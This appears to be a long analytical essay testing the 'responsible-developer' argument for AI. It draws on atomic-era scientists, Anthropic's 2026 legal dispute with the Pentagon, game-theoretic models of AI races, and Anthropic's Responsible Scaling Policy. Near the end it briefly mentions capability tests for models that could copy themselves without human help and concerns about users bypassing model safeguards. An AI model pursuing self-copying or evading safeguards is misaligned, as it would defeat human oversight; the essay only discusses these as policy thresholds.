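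Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter in 1939, tried to reach Truman in 1945. In May he went to see James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who thought the bomb would make the Russians easier to deal with. In July Szilard wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which he and 69 colleagues signed. He conceded that atomic attacks might well be effective, but asked Truman not to order any unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. He argued that the American lead brought "the obligation of restraint".

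Oppenheimer stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Los Alamos. Atomic Archive recounts that Groves held the petition and the poll until 1 August and then filed both away, so Truman never saw them. Gene Dannen, who put the petition online, found lists in the same archive file that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

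The petition might have changed nothing even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese government publicly dismissed them. Truman could have said that he had met Szilard's main condition, though the declaration didn't mention the atomic bomb or say whether the emperor could stay. Groves's interference is good evidence that the scientists had no reliable way to reach the president, but weaker evidence that they would have persuaded him.

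### Leaving the project

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. He explained why to the historian Martin Sherwin in a 1989 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*). He said he had agreed to work on a bomb only because he feared the Germans would build one. In March 1944 he was living with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, when Groves came to dinner and remarked that one purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat was shocked to hear this about allies who were doing most of the fighting on land. Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr also made him fear an arms race after the war. In October Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans weren't working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave.

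Security officers then produced a thick dossier on him and accused him of planning to return to England, parachute into Soviet-occupied Poland and hand over the secrets. Rotblat could show that many of the dates and places were wrong, and they let him leave on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. He told the colleagues he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, which was true but wasn't his main reason.

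Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a more complicated account from Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, who argues that the British pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship when other refugees on the British team became British. Late in 1944, Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home and see their old boss, a known Communist. Chadwick could ease the quarrel by removing everyone on his team who wasn't British. Rotblat didn't publish his story until 1985, and he warned then that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. The historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, adds that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark at dinner.

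He could have both had a crisis of conscience and been unwelcome. Either way, his departure didn't slow work on the bomb, and because he couldn't explain why he left, his example couldn't persuade anyone else to leave.

### Sakharov and the Soviet tests

Andrei Sakharov had much better access to those in power than Szilard or Rotblat. He was the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, one of the most decorated scientists in the country, and could telephone Nikita Khrushchev. In November 1955, after a successful test, he proposed a toast, hoping that their bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who was in charge of the test, answered with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should build the weapons and let others aim them.

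Sakharov later estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people through radiation. In 1958 he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, to fly to Yalta and ask Khrushchev not to resume testing. Khrushchev refused. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans. Khrushchev replied in front of the guests that scientists should make bombs and leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and that October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, which his team had designed.

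The following year he tried to prevent a single test he considered pointless because it nearly duplicated another. He appealed to the minister responsible and then to Khrushchev, but the test went ahead.

Sakharov may have had one success. In 1962 he urged the minister to revive an old American proposal to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, and in 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that did this. Sakharov was proud of his part in it, but the proposal was already well known, and the Soviet and American governments had their own reasons to want an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1968, after an essay of his appeared abroad, the authorities removed him from weapons work.

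### Companies that run what they sell

After physicists hand over a bomb, its owner can use it without them. An AI company, by contrast, usually sells access to a model that runs on its own computers or a partner's. The company can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, and train the model to refuse certain requests. It also decides what to change in the next version. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these powers.

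Companies sometimes restrict a military customer's use of their technology. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had by then moved the recordings, apparently intending to take them to Amazon. Microsoft could not prevent the unit from continuing the surveillance on another company's servers.

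Google had been in a similar position in 2018, when it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Its engineers succeeded where the Chicago scientists had failed, largely because Google needed them and they could easily find work elsewhere.

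Google removed the list in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that democracies should lead the global competition over AI. They were using a short version of the responsible-developer argument to justify dropping a limit on use. Project Maven had continued without Google. The software company Palantir now runs the project's successor and had built Anthropic's Claude models into it.

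### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The fullest account of their dispute with the company is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Under the terms in force in January 2026, the military could use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

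The two limits existed only in a contract. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the equivalent safeguard only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. The company had no direct view of how the military used its model and no technical means of enforcing the limits.

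Anthropic had set limits on two uses of its technology and left the military to decide the rest. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International had described the attack as an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, most of them children. Amodei added that using Claude in that way would not have broken Anthropic's limits.

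In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to run autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

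Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over his department. If Anthropic didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He would also cut it off from everyone who did business with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

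Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

**What Anthropic's rivals accepted.** OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted the wording about lawful use, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract also reflected OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. Google and xAI signed contracts too. Hegseth's January order suggests that all of them had to accept any lawful use. The Pentagon may not use their models for the things Anthropic refused, because American law and the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons still apply. But it has more freedom if it decides for itself what is lawful than if it has also agreed to a supplier's limits.

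Not everyone at those companies agreed with their employers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

**The courts.** Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, had denied the company a proper chance to respond, and had exceeded its powers. The government had justified the designation by saying Anthropic kept a back door into its models, but it retreated from that claim during the case. Lin lifted the wider ban, but her order does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, as The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge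 to US supply chain risk label* reports.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

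The two courts seem to disagree about how much control Anthropic has, partly because they were considering different models. Lin was right that the company can't access or change a model it has already delivered, while the appeals judges were thinking about how it might design the next one. An AI company's most lasting influence comes from training new versions, which is also what worries a military customer.

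On 5 October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider federal ban remains blocked.

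Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, that a supplier of critical military software creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful uses. A second objection is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Even Szilard asked Truman to decide rather than claiming the decision for the scientists. On the other side, MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that companies will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. Both arguments concern who ought to decide, whereas Premise 2 depends only on the factual claim that developers have a say. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had the power to refuse but not to set the terms.

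### What gives a developer a lasting say

The most obvious difference between Szilard and Amodei is ownership. The Army owned the bombs, so Szilard could only ask. Anthropic owns Claude, so it could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, and the government had to threaten it rather than give it orders. But ownership mainly gives a developer the right to withhold its own technology, and no say over what a customer does with somebody else's.

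A refusal therefore matters more when the developer is hard to replace. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, to switch on the company's Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea so that Ukraine could guide naval drones towards the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying he feared escalation. Ukraine had no comparable service, so his decision settled the matter. People still dispute whether he prevented harm or protected an invader's warships. The episode shows that a developer can have a decisive say over a military operation, but not that it will use that power well.

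Customers who depend on a continuing service also can't leave quickly. According to a BBC report in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, seven months after Hegseth announced that he was dropping it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are painful to remove once they are part of a larger one. The Pentagon's dependence gave Anthropic time but didn't change the outcome. It may have made the government more hostile, since officials have more reason to coerce a supplier they can't do without. Hegseth considered using the Defense Production Act, which he would have been unlikely to do if he could have replaced Anthropic overnight.

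AI models also go out of date within months, so a customer who quarrels with a leading developer soon goes without its newer ones. This gives AI developers an advantage that bomb designers lack, because a stored bomb does not go out of date as quickly. Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model even while defending the blacklisting.

The biggest difference between 1945 and 2026 is legal protection. The Chicago scientists worked under wartime secrecy and couldn't take their case to the newspapers or to a judge. Anthropic did both, and Lin's ruling protects companies that criticise the government. But the government can still choose other suppliers, and officials have other powers. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, citing the risk that users could bypass the models' security restrictions.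 It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after the two sides agreed on guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

Formal rights can also disappear when their holder is weak. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain had helped build the bomb and, unlike any of the scientists, had a written veto. It gave its consent in July 1945 with little debate. In 1948, when it needed American cooperation more than the Americans needed its consent, it gave up the veto.

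This puts premise 2 in some tension with premise 1. People who use the responsible-developer argument say that a rival is close behind, but the closer the rival, the more easily a customer can replace a developer that sets limits. The rival's nationality matters, because the Pentagon can replace a careful American company with OpenAI, Google or xAI but won't buy its AI from China. Anthropic's two limits could have bound the Pentagon only if those companies had insisted on them too, or if Congress had made them law.

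## What competition does to caution, in models and in an experiment

Premise 3 of the responsible-developer argument is that a developer with a real say over its technology can stay careful while rivals try to overtake it. Nobody can test this by rerunning the Manhattan Project without the Germans, so economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races, in which they can change one thing at a time. In most of these models, competition makes developers less careful, even when they all understand the danger. Two researchers have also run an experiment in which volunteers raced each other, with less clear results.

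### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that several later ones extend. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with probability *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.2 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

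A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins; if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

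Each team in this model would choose complete safety if it had no rivals, and a disaster hurts all the teams equally.

### How much caution a lead can buy

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d* and has safety *s*. The rival can win only by setting its safety below *s* − *d*. If it goes just below that level, its expected payoff is also just under *s* − *d*, because a safe win is worth 1. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore does better by undercutting the leader when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

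So the leader can keep its safety only up to *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With a lead of 0.2, it works out as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row, but its safety exceeds the rival's by exactly the size of its lead, so it would lose if it took any more care.

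The lead and the teams' knowledge of the danger are the same in every row, so the leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.2 only because the teams think worse of each other. A developer that believes only it can be trusted has a high *e*. That belief makes the responsible-developer argument persuasive, but it also makes the race more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the rival's. A leader that thought well of its rival would still have to cut its safety to 0.2 if the rival saw the leader's victory as a disaster. A careful developer that is behind and trusts nobody else can do harm without winning, because it forces the leader to hurry. A leader could take more precautions if it gave its rival less reason to fear its victory.

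A high *e* can be justified. The physicists of 1939 had good reason to think a German victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. But teams act on the enmity they feel, so a developer that wrongly thinks the worst of its rival makes the race just as dangerous as one that is right.

### Knowing more, and having more rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability usually matters more than cutting corners.

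The case in which teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, is the easiest to solve. Each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount divided by *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

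With *µ* set to 1, their formulas for all three cases give these chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the safest situation is one in which teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team without this information has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is weak or that a rival is close. Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, or only their own, depends on enmity and on *µ*.

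More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, the winner among many teams is likely to be a strong one that doesn't need to cut corners on safety. With the importance of capability (*µ*) set at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five.

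A careful developer that enters a race adds a team to it. In the model, when everyone knows everything and enmity is 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 75 per cent. This is a somewhat unfair test of the responsible-developer argument, because the newcomer is no more careful by nature than the others.

### Races that luck can decide

In the basic race the higher score always wins, however small the difference, but real research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the lower score sometimes wins. A state whose score is higher by *g* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5, and 98 per cent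 if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the basic race, where the leader's safety is *d*/*e*.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If cutting corners hardly improves a state's odds, it has little reason to do so, and as *m* approaches zero both states choose complete safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures and people can see what remains to be done. They note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and they became more secretive and more willing to take risks. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the Second World War by then, which could explain the change by itself.

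Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If two states discover that they are far apart, the weaker one largely gives up and the stronger one can relax. If they discover that they are nearly level, they cut safety sharply. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, openness made the race safer when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented an American build-up in the 1950s by credibly showing how few missiles it had. The Americans hurried when Sputnik showed them that they were slightly behind. Neither example tests the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose both to illustrate it.

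They also let one state care more than the other about avoiding a disaster. They have democracies and autocracies in mind, but the same mathematics could describe a careful company and a careless one. The more careful state chooses less safety against a careless rival than it would against another careful state. So, contrary to premise 3, a careful developer gives up some of its care when it competes, and gives up more against a careless rival, the kind the responsible-developer argument warns about.

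In the model so far, only the winner could cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take less care. Each benefits less from its own precautions, since the other's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway.

### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

Some developers join a race partly to do safety research. In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how that research could backfire. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits long enough will learn to deploy the technology without risk, unless its rival wins or causes a disaster first.

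In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk, the states can settle into an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while one is behind, and both deploy the weaker version if they draw level. If safety researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version to 16 per cent, this cautious equilibrium disappears, and both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. The safety improvement therefore moves them from waiting, or running a 5 per cent risk, to running a 16 per cent risk on each attempt.

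Economists call this risk compensation. Safety research can increase the danger when a technology is just dangerous enough to make people hold back and a partial improvement persuades them to go ahead, but it isn't generally harmful. Once the states are deploying their most powerful versions, any further improvement in safety reduces the danger. They are more likely to be doing so already when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to help then. The sudden jump in the example is probably due in part to the model's simplicity, because a state can choose between only a few versions.

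Stafford and colleagues also find that a lead can be dangerous. In the basic race, a bigger lead always allows more safety. In their model, a state that is behind can win by deploying early, and it will take that gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. The race then becomes safer if the lagging state catches up. But if enmity is moderate, or the state is hopelessly far behind, it prefers to wait, and the race is safer with a clear leader. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to build a healthy American lead and spend some of it on safety could therefore lead China either to wait or to deploy early, depending on how much China feared an American victory and how capable it was.

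### Companies that can respond to each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. Both companies care only about their profits, which a disaster would permanently end for both.

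When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but "pacing" is, meaning that a company that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses until the research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Purely selfish companies could therefore hold back without any agreement or law, a result more favourable to premise 3 than those of the other models. But they would have to recognise the danger, since a company that thought the risk was low would race.

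Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Ignorance is safest in Armstrong's model because the teams can't react to one another, so they use information only to judge how much safety they need to sacrifice. Companies that can react also use information to detect cheating and respond to it.

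*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the much bleaker argument that the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both sides doesn't affect the decision to go first. If a company would suffer equally whoever caused the disaster, fear of disaster gives it no reason to let its rival go first. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because in their model a leader that pauses reduces the danger. The disagreement is over whether holding back prevents a disaster or only changes who causes it, which is much the same question as premise 1.

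*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the danger of racing. In the paper's model, three AI companies decide how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable, during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance.

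The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The speed is therefore an assumption, and the model estimates only what might follow from it. Its most useful result is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because the others slow down only part of the way. Gan also finds that making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 54 per cent if they kept racing. Gan expects the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 to do little to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

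If every company immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever the companies published.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a fixed pool of resources divided among companies. The more companies share the pool, the more of it they spend on speed and the less on safety. Above a certain market size, companies race to AGI even though they would expect to lose by reaching it. A cautious public developer can improve matters by joining the race, but only in some circumstances, which gives the responsible-developer argument some support.

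### A race between volunteers

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each person to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Players also earned money each round.

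| Player's choice | Earnings if the rival chooses Safe | Earnings if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Losers keep their earnings however often they chose Unsafe.

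Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each over an average race. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. However, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can take the whole prize by choosing Unsafe in just one round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, doing so raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

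The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

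They then used logistic regression to look for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A positive coefficient means that a factor goes with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. The coefficient was 0.86 in a simple version of the analysis, enough to raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to 70 per cent. It was 0.64 or 0.61 in versions that let the effects of past choices and race position depend on one another. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, though this was less certain.

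Players may copy their rivals less than it seems, because two people who both like to choose Unsafe will look as if they are copying each other. Another analysis the researchers had planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last choice was only 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

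The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still. In the simpler versions of the analysis, people who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, with coefficients of 0.106 and 0.065, neither statistically significant. This may be because people who keep choosing Unsafe tend to get ahead. In the fullest version, the effect of being one step further ahead depends on what happened in the previous round.

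| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

There was little sign that being ahead made people cautious and falling behind made them reckless, except after both players had chosen Safe. Even that result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out the first-round choice (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the relationship was reversed.

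Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns came from exploration and don't establish cause and effect. A more basic problem with using the experiment to test premise 3 is that every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group of people developing the technology alone, the experiment can't show how much competition reduces caution.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game, along with versions for three to five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to their rivals and to being behind. Adding players didn't steadily make them more reckless. But a model could recite the rules while losing track of the race, and rewording the same game could change its choices. Such simulations are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about human developers.

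### Customers, laws and harm to everyone else

The models mostly leave out reputation, as well as the customers, regulation and liability that Askell and colleagues credited with keeping drug companies careful. Gan, for example, leaves the companies' income from customers out of the final payoff. In the experiment, nobody could lose business by choosing Unsafe. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that fierce competition may weaken these incentives to be careful for AI companies.

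The models usually count the harm a disaster would do to the developers themselves, but they leave out the harm to everyone else. In the basic race, a disaster is equally bad for every team, and the teams still cut their safety. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to hold back if they took some account of harm to others. The experiment left out shared harm, because a setback hurt only the winner.

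The two-team example can show roughly how much these omissions might matter. Each variation starts from a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 and changes one thing. The sizes of the changes are only illustrations.

| Change to the race | Safety the leader can keep |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| A rival that wins by undercutting loses 0.3 in sales or fines | 0.5 |
| The law forbids either team to go below 0.5 | 0.7 |
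| Both teams value a disaster at −4 instead of 0, because of the harm to others | 1 |

In the second row, the fine or lost sales work like a larger lead, because the rival gains less by overtaking. In the third, the rival can't go below 0.5, so the leader can stay 0.2 above that and still win. In the last, the rival cares so much about avoiding a disaster that it no longer wants to win by cutting corners. In each of these races, developers can compete fiercely and still be quite cautious.

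But all of these changes have to affect the rival. Suppose the law in the third row applies only to the leader, as it might if the rival were in another country. The leader keeps its safety at 0.5, and the rival overtakes it with a safety of just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70 per cent, lower than the 80 per cent in the original race, because the rival can beat a careful opponent without giving up as much safety. A leader with an enmity of 1 would see no benefit, since it regards the rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

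## Do promises of caution survive competition?

In the simplest race models, developers reduce safety as soon as a rival comes close enough. Real AI companies have tried to commit themselves to certain precautions by promising them publicly. The strictest such promise is a pause commitment, in which a developer says it will stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fall behind. Premise 3 of the responsible-developer argument, that a careful developer stays careful when it competes, would look much stronger if companies kept these promises even when doing so put them at a competitive disadvantage.

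### What makes a promise binding

A binding promise has a clear trigger, somebody other than the company judges whether the trigger has been reached, and the company loses something if it breaks the promise. Breaking a promise might gain a company *G*, but outsiders would notice with probability *q*, and the company would then lose *F* through fines or the departure of customers or staff. A company that cared only about these consequences would keep the promise as long as *qF* was greater than *G*. If *F* is 30 and outsiders have an even chance of noticing, such a company would keep the promise as long as breaking it would gain less than 15.

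Competition mostly raises *G*. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing for a month, but one with a rival three weeks behind may lose first place. A vague trigger lowers *q*, because the company can say the promise doesn't apply yet. Some executives keep their word even when it isn't in the company's interest, but hoping they will isn't enough to support the responsible-developer argument.

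### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic (2023) made the best-known pause commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set out the safeguards required for certain dangerous capabilities. A model reached ASL-3, for example, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it passed half of a set of tests of whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

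Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. It also wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. Anthropic was slightly more guarded when it announced the policy, writing that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

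The trigger was reasonably clear for self-copying and much less clear for weapons. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached it, and the main penalty for breaking the promise was damage to its reputation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several revisions that the company then made. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating the self-copying threshold as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month.

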